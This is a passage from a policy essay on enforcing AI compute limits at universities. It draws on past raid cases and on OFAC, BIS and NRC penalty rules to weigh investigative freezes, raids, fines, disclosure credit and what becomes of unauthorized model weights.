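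The FBI's search found neither the vials nor a thief, and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist’s Trial Focuses on Money* called it "intensive but fruitless". The search was not needed to uncover the shadow contracts, because the university had learned of them in July 2002 from a drug-company representative. Its auditors had written to Butler about them four days before he reported the vials missing. The inquiry may, however, have helped investigators find the mislabeled package. Prosecutors argued that the two sets of charges belonged together because Butler had also hidden contracts for his plague research from the university, and the appeals court upheld the joint trial.

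The response on the first night can reasonably be defended, because missing plague could have killed people, whoever had taken it. Even Butler's lawyer accepted that the government had to take the report seriously. Andrew McCarthy, a former federal prosecutor, told CBS News that the response was not "remotely heavy-handed" and that scientists had to change their habits after 2001 like everyone else. But the danger was a much weaker justification once agents had ruled out theft, so it can justify the hospital alert more easily than the later removal of a family's computers.

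### Harmless bacteria in Buffalo

The wife of Steve Kurtz, an art professor at the University at Buffalo, died of heart failure at their home on May 11, 2004. Emergency responders noticed bacteria cultures in the house and called the FBI, and agents from a terrorism task force arrived in white biohazard suits, according to The Buffalo News. Kurtz belonged to an artists' group called the Critical Art Ensemble and planned to use the bacteria in a project about genetically modified food.

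Investigators found three microbes: *Bacillus atrophaeus*, *Serratia marcescens* and a harmless variant of *E. coli*. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Art or Bioterrorism?*, none appears on a list of "select agents", the pathogens that the American government controls most tightly. A laboratory could have shown this from samples.

The prosecution was ultimately about the purchase. Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered the bacteria for his own laboratory and forwarded them to Kurtz. They were worth $256, according to CAA News' *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008). In June 2004 a grand jury indicted each man on two counts of mail fraud and two of wire fraud. Each count carried a maximum sentence of five years, according to Miller's *Genetics, art profs indicted*. Ferrell had used his university account, so the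 order would have left records in Pittsburgh even if no one had searched Kurtz's house in Buffalo.

Rhizome's *Federal Judge Gives Go-ahead in Kurtz CAE Case* reports that a judge refused to recommend excluding the evidence from Kurtz's home. The search therefore survived that challenge, even though the case failed. Ferrell pleaded guilty in October 2007 to a misdemeanor, "mailing an injurious article". His family said he pleaded guilty because of his health, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2008). He had suffered three strokes and two bouts of cancer since the prosecution began. He was sentenced to a $500 fine and a year of unsupervised release, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt prof gets fined for mailing bacteria* (2008).

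On April 21, 2008, after Kurtz had waited almost four years, Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the charges against him. Arcara ruled that the indictment was "insufficient on its face" (Beebe and Herbeck, 2008, *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*), meaning that even if the government proved everything it alleged, it would not have proved the crime. The microbiologist Richard Ebright told Katsnelson that the case had "no substance" (*Bioterror art case dismissed*).

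### Seized computers at Steve Jackson Games

The oldest of the three cases is the closest to a compute investigation. In early 1990 the US Secret Service was looking for a document that someone had copied from the phone company BellSouth, describing the 911 emergency system. Its suspect, Loyd Blankenship, ran an electronic bulletin board from his home in Austin, Texas, and worked at a local publisher called Steve Jackson Games. He also helped administer the company's bulletin board, Illuminati, where 365 people exchanged messages. He could probably delete anything on it.

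On March 1 agents searched the company and took three computers and more than 300 disks, which held the draft and backups of a book almost ready for publication. In *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. US Secret Service* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas found that the agent in charge had probably misunderstood Illuminati's welcome screen, which jokingly announced a "secret computer system" run by an ancient conspiracy. A few hours of checking would have shown him that the company was a legitimate publisher whose owner was willing to help. His affidavit also stated that the 911 document had cost $79,449 to produce, though Reason describes it as a $13 document.

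The agent feared that Blankenship would erase the evidence or had written a program to do so. The court accepted that concern as legitimate, but the concern did not explain why the Secret Service kept most of the originals until late June. Computer experts on hand could have copied everything within hours, and the agent admitted that the originals could have gone back within eight days at most. The Secret Service also claimed to have searched the users' private messages only by keyword. The court did not believe this, and found that Secret Service staff had read all the messages and deleted some.

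The company spent $8,781 on recovery, lost $42,259 in profit and laid off eight employees because money from sales arrived late. The court awarded it both sums, plus $1,000 to each of the five plaintiffs. It awarded nothing for later years, because the publicity had eventually helped sales. By the time of the judgment, three years after the search, prosecutors had not charged Blankenship or anyone else.

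The court let the warrant stand but found that the Secret Service broke the law by keeping a publisher's unpublished work after it knew what it had, and by seizing every message on the system. Federal law already provided a narrower route, under which agents could have asked a court for the relevant messages, the company could have objected to an excessive burden, and someone could have made backup copies. An American lab with draft papers on its servers might well bring a similar claim, although the court's reasoning concerned a commercial publisher.

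All three cases are famous because they went badly, so they can't show how often raids succeed. Still, investigators could have learned the most important facts by gentler means. Auditors were already examining Butler's contracts, a laboratory could have identified Kurtz's bacteria, and a telephone call would have reached Steve Jackson.

### What a raid would do to a university cluster

A university cluster usually serves many groups. If officers removed sixteen H100s for nearly four months, as long as the Secret Service kept Steve Jackson's computers, users would lose about 45,000 GPU-hours. Those hours would be worth about $160,000 at the rental price implied by MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for a 10^24 FLOP run. The loss would accumulate much faster on a national machine, since the 4,096 chips that trained Apertus could provide more than twice as many GPU-hours in a day.

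An abrupt shutdown would also destroy work in progress. The Apertus team could have restarted from a recent checkpoint, but a biologist running a three-day simulation may have saved nothing. An operator could avoid most of this loss by accepting no new jobs and letting the running jobs finish, provided none of the running jobs belongs to the suspected run.

The same disks may hold medical records, interviews or genetic data from participants in unrelated studies, who agreed to let researchers use the data for a stated purpose and did not expect police to read it. Officers who copy the whole storage system would obtain all of it, and the Illuminati users' experience suggests that a promise to search only by keyword is not enough protection. A warrant should name particular accounts and folders, and someone outside the investigation should remove unrelated personal data before investigators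 see the copy.

Seizing a cluster can be especially harmful to doctoral students, because a thesis may depend on code and results that exist only there. A student who loses them for four months could miss a submission date or run out of funding. A backup on a disk in the same room may not help, because agents could seize it too, as the Secret Service did. The authority could prevent most of this harm by returning working copies within a week, unless the files are part of the restricted model.

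Finally, a raid can discourage labs from reporting their own overruns. Butler's troubles began when he reported that samples were missing. William Greenough, a colleague at Johns Hopkins, told CBS News that laboratories did not generally keep careful catalogs of their samples, and that it was perhaps remarkable that Butler had noticed any missing. A professor who remembers Butler's case and finds an overrun in her own logs may delete the checkpoint and say nothing. That fear could spread well beyond the lab that officers searched.

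### Copying the weights before a visit

The strongest argument for a raid is that an announced visit gives a deliberate proliferator time to copy the weights. A model stored at 16-bit precision takes up two bytes per parameter, so a 4-billion-parameter model is an 8-gigabyte file, which would take about a minute to transfer over an ordinary one-gigabit network connection. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus is 140 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes and would fit on a portable drive. Notice of 24 hours is far more time than either transfer needs. The MIRI draft lets officials check people and vehicles during that day, but those checks would not stop someone from sending the file over the network.

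A copy of the weights is also permanent. An authority that is too gentle with a lab that has falsified its accounts can investigate again later, but it may not get a second chance with a lab that has a buyer for the weights. If the model is dangerous enough, this risk could justify disrupting quite a few innocent labs.

But an authority does not have to go through the laboratory door to surprise a lab, because the operator can lock the files from a keyboard. The freeze should happen in a particular order, before anyone contacts the researchers:

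1. The operator blocks outgoing network traffic from the project and disables its members' passwords and access keys.
2. It makes a read-only copy of the project's storage, so that nobody can alter or delete the evidence.
3. It saves a checkpoint of the current run and stops the job.
4. It preserves the scheduler and file-transfer logs, and only then does the authority notify the lab.

If the operator stopped the job first, a student watching the run would notice and could copy the weights before her password stopped working. The transfer logs may also show that a large file has already left and where it went. A raid on the lab might miss that transfer if the file went straight from the cluster to a machine abroad.

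The freeze should cover one project and expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. An innocent group would lose some time, but other groups on the cluster could keep working. The authority could also act on weak evidence without accusing anyone.

The nearest equivalent in the MIRI draft is Article VII, which lists remote deactivation of chips as one possible safeguard and requires operators to power chips off when inspectors cannot be sure that the chips are doing only permitted work. Either measure would stop a training run but would not protect a finished model, because someone could still copy the weights from disk with every AI chip in the building switched off. A compute authority would therefore need explicit power over storage and networks as well as chips.

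Sometimes a freeze will not be enough. The operator may be part of the scheme and warn the lab, or only pretend to comply. In a small department, the suspected lab may itself be the server's operator. Copies may already be on laptops or home computers, or with a foreign cloud company that ignores the request. In those cases the authority has good reason to search without warning.

The authority should still check who controls the machines before it concludes that the operator is complicit. Blankenship could delete files on his employer's system, but his employer was innocent and could have locked him out. At a university, the authority might bypass the lab's administrator and go to the head of research computing, who can usually cut off a department's network connection even without access to its servers.

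### Deciding how to enter

A workable rule is to use the least forceful measure that would still secure the weights if the lab turned out to be hostile:

- When the model poses little hazard, the authority should request records and arrange an inspection.
- When the model may be hazardous and the operator is trustworthy, the authority should have the project frozen before it contacts the lab, and then inspect.
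- When there is also evidence of deliberate proliferation, and a specific place that the freeze can't reach, it should add a raid on that place under a warrant.
- When the operator may be complicit, it should raid without warning the operator or the lab.

A rough calculation shows how hazard and suspicion interact. The expected cost of each option is its direct cost plus the harm from an escaped copy, weighted by the probability of an escape:

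expected cost = direct cost + P(deliberate) × P(copy escapes if deliberate) × harm

All the figures below are assumptions chosen for illustration. An agreed inspection costs $20,000 in direct disruption, a freeze with an inspection costs $100,000, a raid costs $2 million, and a freeze followed by a raid costs $2.1 million. The $2 million includes lost computing and research time, legal costs, and the loss of reports from other labs, which is the hardest part to estimate. An escaped copy does $1 million of harm if the model is low-hazard and $100 million if it is high-hazard. As in the earlier example about base rates, the probability that the overrun was deliberate is 3 percent without any sign of bad faith and 33 percent with one.

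If the lab is a deliberate proliferator, we assume that a copy escapes 90 percent of the time with an agreed inspection, 30 percent with a freeze and inspection, 20 percent with a raid alone and 10 percent with a freeze followed by a raid. If the operator is complicit, a freeze only warns the lab, and the probability rises to 90 percent for both options that include a freeze. The table gives the expected costs in millions of dollars, with the lowest in each row in bold.

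| Situation | Agreed inspection | Freeze and inspection | Freeze, then raid | Raid alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazard, no sign of bad faith | **0.05** | 0.11 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| High hazard, no sign of bad faith | 2.72 | **1.00** | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| High hazard, one sign | 29.7 | 10.0 | **5.4** | 8.6 |
| High hazard, one sign, complicit operator | 29.7 | 29.8 | 31.8 | **8.6** |

In the second row, for example, a freeze and inspection costs $0.1 million directly. The expected harm is 0.03 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $0.9 million, which brings the total to $1 million. A raid would reduce the expected harm further, but 97 of every 100 raids in that situation would hit an innocent lab.

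With an honest operator, adding a raid to the freeze costs another $2 million and lowers the chance of escape by 20 percentage points if the lab is guilty. For a model that could do $100 million of harm, the raid is worthwhile once the probability of deliberate proliferation passes 10 percent. If an escaped copy would do only $10 million of harm, the raid would break even only if the authority were certain of guilt. The threshold rises in proportion to the cost of the raid, so if the raid cost $5 million, the threshold for the more harmful model would be 25 percent.

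These calculations leave out fairness to the people whose offices and homes officers would search. If the probability of guilt is 33 percent, two raids in three would hit an innocent lab, and a judge could reasonably refuse a warrant on that evidence even though a raid has the lower expected cost. If the operator is honest, the authority could ask the judge to extend the freeze while it looked for a second, independent sign. In the earlier example, where the second sign was somewhat weaker evidence than the first, the two together raised the probability to 86 percent.

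## Setting a proportionate sanction

After the authority has measured and classified an overrun and examined the lab, it has to decide what the lab should lose. A sanction should leave the lab no better off than if it had obeyed, discourage other labs from doing the same, and leave the authority something harsher to use next time. It also has to be mild enough that labs keep reporting their own mistakes. These aims conflict. A fine large enough to deter a deliberate proliferator might lead an honest professor to delete her logs rather than report an overrun. If the fine is small enough that she still reports, the proliferator might treat it as a routine expense.

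### What the computation is worth

American trade agencies base many of their fines on the value of the transaction, and a compute authority could base its fines on the price of computing. An H100 working in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. Scher and colleagues explain that MIRI's estimate of $1 million for such a run assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic, 50 percent utilization and October 2025 rental prices for NVIDIA's newer B200 chips. In 16-bit at 40 percent utilization, the same chips would take two and a half times as long, so the run would cost about $2.5 million, equivalent to about $3.60 per H100-hour. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would cost about $25,000.

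The professor who exceeded her cap by 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP therefore used $20,000 to $33,000 of unauthorized computing in a run worth about $150,000. A fine based on the whole run would be roughly five to seven times as large as one based on the excess. Basing her fine on the excess is fairer because the authority had approved the rest. If a lab never asked for permission, its fine should be based on the whole run.

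Rental prices change, so the authority should use the actual cloud bill where there is one. BIS, the export-control office that issued the rule on renting chips, already uses invoices to value transactions. Its penalty guidelines, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, generally count a leased item at the value of the lease.

The cost of computing is often a poor measure of what the lab gained, which might be a prize, a grant or a patent. The bitcoins mined on NSF's supercomputers, for example, eventually sold for about five times the cost of the computer time. NSF took the bitcoins themselves, so it didn't have to guess their future value. An authority can similarly take away the benefit of a run, for instance by making the lab give up a grant it won with the results.

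### The gain and the chance of detection

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that someone considering a crime weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If the offender keeps the gain even when caught, a fine deters only if

fine ≥ gain ÷ chance of detection

Suppose a lab can beat a rival to a result worth $200,000 to it by skipping the permit procedure. If the authority catches one such lab in four, the fine must be at least $800,000 ($200,000 ÷ 0.25) for the expected fine to cancel the gain. A fine of $200,000 would leave the lab $150,000 ahead on average.

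If the authority also takes the gain away from the labs it catches, the fine can fall to $600,000, since each of those labs still loses $800,000 in total. Better detection lowers the required fine further. If the computing center reported every large run automatically and the chance of detection rose to 80 percent, a fine of $250,000 would be enough even if the lab kept the gain. A university is much better off with likely detection and a smaller fine than with a small chance of a ruinous penalty, which would make one unlucky department pay for all the labs that weren't caught.

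The condition assumes that the lab weighed the gain against the risk of a penalty. A student who misplaced a decimal point did no such weighing, so a fine can only encourage her university to install better checks. Scholz's evidence that the size of a penalty mattered little in American workplaces also suggests caution. Fines also can't deter some proliferators. If a buyer offered $50 million for the weights and the chance of detection were 25 percent, the formula would require a fine of $200 million, which no research group could pay. The authority would have to rely on prison and on stopping the transfer.

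### Starting low and escalating

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed arranging an agency's responses in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes civil fines, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the license. The regulator moves back down when the violator starts to cooperate. Most cases should end near the base, partly because everyone knows the regulator can go as far as revoking a license.

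Starting with a mild response suits universities because it does little harm when most overruns are honest. If a lab then ignores a clear warning, that is evidence about its good faith that no investigation of the first overrun could have provided. Starting mildly also limits the damage from the authority's own errors, since a mistaken warning letter is much easier to undo than two years in prison.

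But if every lab knows that its first violation will bring only a letter, it can decide to make one illegal run and accept the letter. A large university might have fifty groups, each able to do this once. The pyramid also depends on the regulator and the violator meeting again, and a deliberate proliferator needs to succeed only once. By the time the authority moved from a letter to a fine, the buyer would have had the weights for months.

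The authority can meet these objections and still keep the pyramid. It should remove any gain from a violation at every level, including the lowest, so that a lenient response never leaves a lab ahead. It should count violations by university as well as by group. It should also use the five categories of blame to decide where on the pyramid a case starts, so that a lab caught selling restricted weights goes straight to prosecutors, while an honest first overrun would still begin with a letter.

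### Two penalty tables

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, enforces trade embargoes and asset freezes. Its guidelines, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, begin by listing the responses it can choose from. OFAC can take no action, or it can send a *cautionary letter*, which expresses concern without deciding whether anyone broke the law. A *Finding of Violation* formally records a breach but carries no fine. This is close to what Goldschmidt wanted the IAEA to do with South Korea, and it shows that an agency can, in practice, record a violation without penalizing it. Stronger responses include civil fines and referral to prosecutors.

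When OFAC does impose a fine, it first asks whether the case was *egregious*, meaning particularly serious, and whether the violator disclosed it voluntarily. In judging egregiousness it puts the most emphasis on willfulness or recklessness and on what the violator's managers knew. It also gives substantial weight to the harm done and to the violator's size and experience. The two answers determine the base fine:

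- In an egregious case, the base is the legal maximum, which under the main embargo statute is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Disclosure halves it.
- In an ordinary case that the violator disclosed, the base is half the value of the transaction, up to $188,850.
- In an ordinary case that OFAC learned of some other way, the base comes from a schedule that rounds up. A transaction worth between $50,000 and $100,000, for example, brings a base fine of $100,000.

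OFAC then adjusts the base fine, generally taking off up to 25 percent for a first violation in five years and 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation by someone who did not disclose the violation. It must send the violator a notice of the proposed fine and consider any reply. The final fine cannot exceed the proposed one by more than 10 percent unless OFAC sends a revised notice.

BIS uses the same two questions for export violations, but since September 2024 its base fines have been set as maximums instead of fixed amounts. Under the older guidelines, a disclosed ordinary violation had a base fine of half the transaction value, up to $125,000, according to Steptoe's *New BIS Enforcement Guidance Yields Useful Insight But Few Practical Changes*. The BIS table now says "up to" half the value, with no dollar cap. Thompson Hine's *BIS Enhances Its Enforcement Discretion, Revamps Voluntary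 Self-Disclosure Process* interprets the revision as a sign of a more aggressive agency. But the revision can lower base fines as well as raise them, since BIS may now start from almost nothing in a trivial case and from millions in a large one.

The table shows how each agency's rules would treat an unauthorized run of 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, worth $60,000, if the run were a transaction under its laws.

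| Type of case | OFAC base fine | BIS base fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, disclosed | $30,000 | up to $30,000 |
| Ordinary, not disclosed | $100,000 | up to $60,000 |
| Egregious, disclosed | $188,850 | up to $182,496 |
| Egregious, not disclosed | $377,700 | up to $364,992 |

The BIS amounts for egregious cases use the legal maximum for 2024. Federal agencies normally raise these limits each year, but the 2025 limits still apply in 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026), a government shutdown prevented statisticians from publishing the price index needed for the adjustment.

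OFAC's table is more predictable, while BIS's approach adapts more easily to unusual cases. A new compute authority should probably start with something closer to OFAC's table, because labs would have no past decisions to guide them and officials would be under pressure to favor famous universities. A published schedule makes such favoritism easier to notice.

The agencies also differ on what makes a case egregious. BIS gives harm the same emphasis as willfulness and knowledge, while OFAC emphasizes harm less. The law behind the BIS guidelines mentions both "the seriousness of the violation" and "the culpability of the violator" (quoted in BIS, 2024). For AI training, the BIS approach would allow a much larger fine for a careless lab that had trained a dangerous model. That is partly fair, because people who handle dangerous things should take more care. But the same student error could then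 cost about six times as much in a virology project as in a project on medieval Latin, so the authority should tell labs beforehand which projects carry the higher risk.

Both sets of guidelines allow for honest mistakes. BIS observes that many violations are isolated, or result from carelessness or a good-faith misreading of the rules, and that a warning letter or no action is often enough. It also considers that one error, such as misclassifying a product, can cause many violations. The same approach would help a lab that used the wrong counting method for forty runs. OFAC considers whether it would probably have licensed the conduct if asked, and whether the violation came just after the rules changed. Both considerations would matter in the first year of a compute limit, when many labs would be running projects they had designed before it existed.

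### How the nuclear regulator grades violations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, grades violations mainly by hazard. An older version of its policy reserved the two highest severity levels for violations with actual or potentially high consequences for public health and safety. Level III violations were cause for significant concern, and Level IV violations were less serious but more than minor. Licensees had to correct minor violations, but inspectors did not normally record them. The South Korean case suggests that a compute authority should record even minor breaches, which would take little extra work because its register would mostly consist of numbers that labs already report.

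After grading the violation, the agency looks at the licensee. In a 1998 review, the NRC endorsed considering the licensee's past performance, whether it found the problem itself, and how well it corrected the problem. The NRC also insisted on discretion, because enforcement "does not lend itself to mechanistic treatment". A university could similarly earn credit for catching an overrun through its own checks and fixing the software that had failed to stop the run.

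Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the commissioners approved changes that allow more flexibility in some base penalties. During that review, *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025) urged the agency to tie severity as closely as possible to the actual risk, and said that similar violations should ideally have similar outcomes. Consistent outcomes are hard to achieve when staff have more discretion, which is another reason for a young authority to keep its rules fairly rigid.

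A compute authority should base fines for training overruns on the excess FLOP, not on how many days the overrun lasted. The nuclear regulator's maximum fine, which PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026) puts at $372,240, applies per violation per day. That makes sense for a leaking pipe, which is more dangerous the longer it leaks. But an overrun of 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days on 16 H100s and less than 5 days on 64, so a daily fine would punish the poorer lab nearly four times as heavily for the same computation. Daily or monthly fines are better suited to a lab that ignores a request for records. OFAC, for example, can fine someone up to $29,150 for failing to provide information, and can repeat the fine each month.

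### Credit for disclosure

A professor who finds an overrun in her own logs can report it or say nothing. If she considers only money, she will compare the fine for reporting with the larger fine for a hidden violation, multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A 50 percent discount for reporting therefore persuades her only if she thinks that chance is above 50 percent. Few labs would think so, because small clusters are hard to monitor.

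OFAC's rounding makes its discount larger in the example above. A lab would pay $30,000 after disclosure and $100,000 without it, so disclosure is cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds 30 percent. The incentive to disclose is much stronger if hiding the overrun makes an ordinary case egregious. The penalty without disclosure is then $377,700, and disclosure is cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds 8 percent.

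BIS now treats a company's deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can lead to a harsher sanction. A compute authority could use the same rule to distinguish a lab that never noticed its overrun from one that noticed and hid it. However, a lab might stop checking its logs to avoid learning anything it would have to report. Requiring labs to reconcile planned and actual FLOP after each run would remove the excuse of not knowing.

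Waiving the fine may still not persuade the professor to report the overrun, because she could also lose the model. If she values the model at $100,000 and would face a fine of $377,700 for hiding the overrun, she gains by reporting only if the chance of detection is above 21 percent. This is a reason to let honest labs keep harmless models where possible.

The definition of disclosure also matters, and OFAC's exclusions show where problems might arise at a university. OFAC gives no disclosure credit for a report that is misleading or seriously incomplete, or that an official suggested. Applying for a license does not count either, so under the same rule a lab could not disclose an overrun by quietly asking for a higher cap. OFAC also withholds credit if a third party, such as a bank, had to report the same violation after blocking the transaction, even if the violator knew nothing of that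 report. If a compute authority applied a similar rule to computing centers that stop runs automatically, a lab might lose its credit within minutes. A better rule would give full credit to any lab that sent a complete account within, say, two weeks of the run, even if the center had reported the overrun first.

Another OFAC rule denies an organization credit if an employee makes the report without senior management's authorization. This is fair insofar as a university should not benefit from a disclosure its managers tried to prevent. But a student who makes such a report needs protection. Article X of the MIRI draft forbids retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation and prosecution. For a foreign doctoral student, whose visa may depend on her supervisor's goodwill, this protection could matter more than any reduction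 in the university's fine.

Evidence that these incentives work is thin. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* reported that BIS had seen no material change in the number of disclosures after it introduced a faster process for minor cases. In The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*, the same official, Matt Axelrod, cites an 80 percent rise in one category of disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year. Neither report shows how many violations companies did not disclose, the number an authority would most like to know.

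Companies also watch how regulators treat those that report their own violations. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says a settlement with Exyte confirms that BIS will fine companies that report themselves when a case involves a major policy concern, such as semiconductors. It warns that companies may handle problems internally if the government gets tougher on disclosures. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a more encouraging case from 2026, in which the Justice Department's National Security Division declined to prosecute under a new self-disclosure policy for the first time, while BIS pursued a parallel civil action over exports to a restricted Chinese party. A compute authority could offer a similar bargain, in which a lab that disclosed early would have a strong case against prosecution but could still face a civil sanction.

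### Who should pay

European law already allows large fines against universities. Articles 99 and 101 of the EU AI Act set the fines, and Wernick and Meding explain that these are aimed mainly at companies but can apply to public bodies. The maximum for prohibited uses of AI, such as certain social scoring systems, is €35 million. That is more than a thousand times the cost of a 10^22 FLOP run, so it is a poor guide to what a university would pay. Because the Act's duties mostly begin with release, a lab that broke a compute limit but kept the model private might owe nothing.

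The university is usually the right body to fine, since it employs the staff, runs the training courses and can require every group to keep a running total of its FLOP. But the money may come from departments that had nothing to do with the run, and if the university is public, the government is partly fining itself. BIS can instead suspend a fine during a probationary period and collect it only if the violator breaks the terms. The university could then spend the money on monitoring software and would still have a reason to comply.

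The principal investigator, the professor in charge of the project, should face a personal sanction if she knew about the overrun or ignored a warning. If only the university were penalized, an ambitious professor could break the limit to get a famous result and face no penalty herself. She should not automatically be liable for a mistake that a careful supervisor would have missed. OFAC considers whether supervisors knew, or should have known, what was happening, and that is a reasonable test for a lab.

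Students should rarely be fined. Most could not afford a meaningful fine, and a student who follows a supervisor's instructions has little power to refuse. Training in the rules is a sensible response to an error. A student who knowingly helps pass on restricted weights should be an exception, because a junior person can copy a file as easily as a senior one.

The NRC also sanctions people outside the organizations it licenses. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC's 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 included some against nonlicensees. Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Clarifying Civil Penalty Process* (2011) describes separate penalties for individuals who release sensitive information about nuclear security but do not work for a licensee or its contractor. The severity depends on the type of information, how available it became to the public, and how much damage it caused or could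 cause. A compute authority could judge leaks of model weights similarly. Unless they sold it, someone who sent a restricted model to one colleague would face a lighter penalty than someone who posted it publicly.

A compute provider should be liable if it agreed to enforce a cap but let a run continue past it, or if it ignored obvious signs that a customer was hiding the run. It should not be liable merely because a lab lied convincingly. A provider with unlimited liability might refuse all academic customers, and the authority would then lose its best source of records. Funders have even less control over daily work, so they should be liable only if they pressed for the unauthorized run or knowingly paid for it. The MIRI draft is broader on banned research, since Article VIII forbids governments to assist it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by providing chips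 for it. A national law that copied the whole list could apply to nearly everyone connected with a project, including the journal that published it.

### Sanctions other than fines

Losing computer time is often a better sanction for academics than a fine, because it takes back what the lab used. The professor's excess is 5,600 to 9,100 H100-hours, or 15 to 24 days on her 16 chips. The authority could deduct that from her next allocation and give the time to other groups. For a deliberate overrun, it could adjust the deduction for the chance of detection. If it catches half of such overruns, it should deduct twice the excess, or four to seven weeks on her cluster. A total ban would be far harsher and mainly hurt the students who need the machine for their theses.

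For violations that are neither egregious nor seriously harmful but deserve more than a warning, BIS can use a *suspended denial order*. The violator agrees to conditions such as staff training and keeps its export privileges as long as it meets them. BIS may also require audits by an outside expert. A compute authority could make a similar agreement with a disorganized lab. Having an outside auditor check the lab's next three runs would probably do more good than a fine.

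A funding bar can be more damaging than either. The three-year bar that investigators recommended in the bitcoin case is reasonable for someone who misused public machines and may have tried to hide it, but it could end the career of a professor who misread a counting rule. The authority could limit the damage by barring her only from grants that pay for large training runs, and by letting her students move their funding to another supervisor.

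Conferences and journals could help with enforcement by asking authors for an authorization number. Wernick and Meding note that the research ethics rules of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, already require compliance with the AI Act. But banning papers based on overruns would give labs a reason to conceal their work, and publications are among the few signs of an overrun that an authority can find without inspecting the lab. A correction attached to the paper, stating that the run exceeded its authorization, would preserve the evidence and still embarrass the lab. None of these measures would deter a deliberate proliferator, who does not need to publish.

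Prosecution should be reserved for people who knew they were breaking the limits, and mostly for those who also sought a restricted capability, passed on weights or falsified records. OFAC and BIS can both refer a case to prosecutors and still impose civil penalties. BIS considers any criminal sentence when it sets its own sanction, which it may reduce to avoid excessive punishment. A compute authority would need a similar rule, because a researcher could otherwise lose her liberty, grants and computer time in three separate proceedings that each looked proportionate alone.

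### Penalties and escalation in the MIRI draft

Article IX of the MIRI draft calls for each government to set penalties that are "proportionate to the severity of the violation" but also sufficient to deter. The clause concerns restricted research, such as work on more efficient training methods. It does not set a scale of penalties for runs over the compute limits, although a government could apply the same standard to them.

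The two requirements can conflict. In the earlier example, a violation worth $200,000 to the lab needed an $800,000 fine because three out of four violators escaped. A court might reasonably find that disproportionate, since the lab that paid was no guiltier than the three that escaped. Governments could reduce the conflict by detecting more violations. They could also choose how to define "severity". If it includes the chance, however small, of contributing to superintelligence, almost any penalty could count as proportionate.

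Scher and colleagues expect penalties may need to be severe. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorized disclosure with fines and prison terms. They also suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They see a place for incentives as well. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills. An AI researcher whose field had become illegal might need similar help.

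Under Article IX, governments are to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries in restricted areas, but researchers who report them are not guaranteed a lower penalty. A government could correct this serious omission with a disclosure rule like OFAC's.

Articles XI and XII deal with disputes between governments. If a government questions another's conduct and the matter is not settled, it can ask the Executive Council for help, and the Council can have the treaty's technical staff gather documents and hold closed sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the country to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend *protective actions* under Article XII. These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, governments should first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa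 bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Read literally, Articles II and XII could make a university a target if one of its professors exceeded the Monitored Threshold without permission. Article XII applies to any "State or other actor" that is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement, and under Article II, governments must assume that unauthorized training over the limits has that aim. But Article XII also requires that any action be necessary and proportionate, and that governments limit harm to civilians wherever practical. A strike on a computer science department would clearly be disproportionate to an ordinary overrun.

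However, the Council reviews protective actions only after they have begun, and its first members are the two governments most likely to take them. A clearer safeguard would be to rule out protective action against any overrun that the lab's own government had already halted and secured. Article XII ends an action once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, and this exclusion would apply the same principle earlier. It would also give governments a reason to deal with their own universities promptly. A government could find it hard to convince a rival that the lab had acted alone if it excused a serious overrun with a private letter. A published finding and a real sanction would be evidence for that claim.

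## License remedies and the fate of the model

An authority that fines a lab must still decide what happens to the model and whether the lab may train another one. The decision about the model depends mostly on how hazardous it is, while the decision about future training depends mostly on how much the lab was to blame and whether it has fixed the cause of the violation. An authority could therefore take a model away from a lab it trusts, or leave a harmless model with a lab it has barred from further large runs.

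### What to do with the weights

If the operator froze the weights at the start of the investigation, the authority has time to choose a longer-term arrangement.

| Remedy | What happens to the weights | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing | The lab keeps an encrypted file and someone else keeps the key | A model that nobody has tested yet | Unencrypted copies may exist elsewhere |
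| Custody | The authority or a third party takes the files, and the lab deletes its own | A hazardous model that is still worth studying, or is needed as evidence | The custodian attracts thieves |
| Supervised use | Researchers send questions to the model on a machine they do not control | A hazardous model that a lab needs for a specific study | It takes staff time |
| Deletion | Everyone known to hold a copy destroys it | A hazardous model with no use that justifies the risk | Nobody can undo it or fully prove it |
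| Retroactive approval | The lab keeps the model as if it had asked first | A model the authority would have approved | It may reward the breach |

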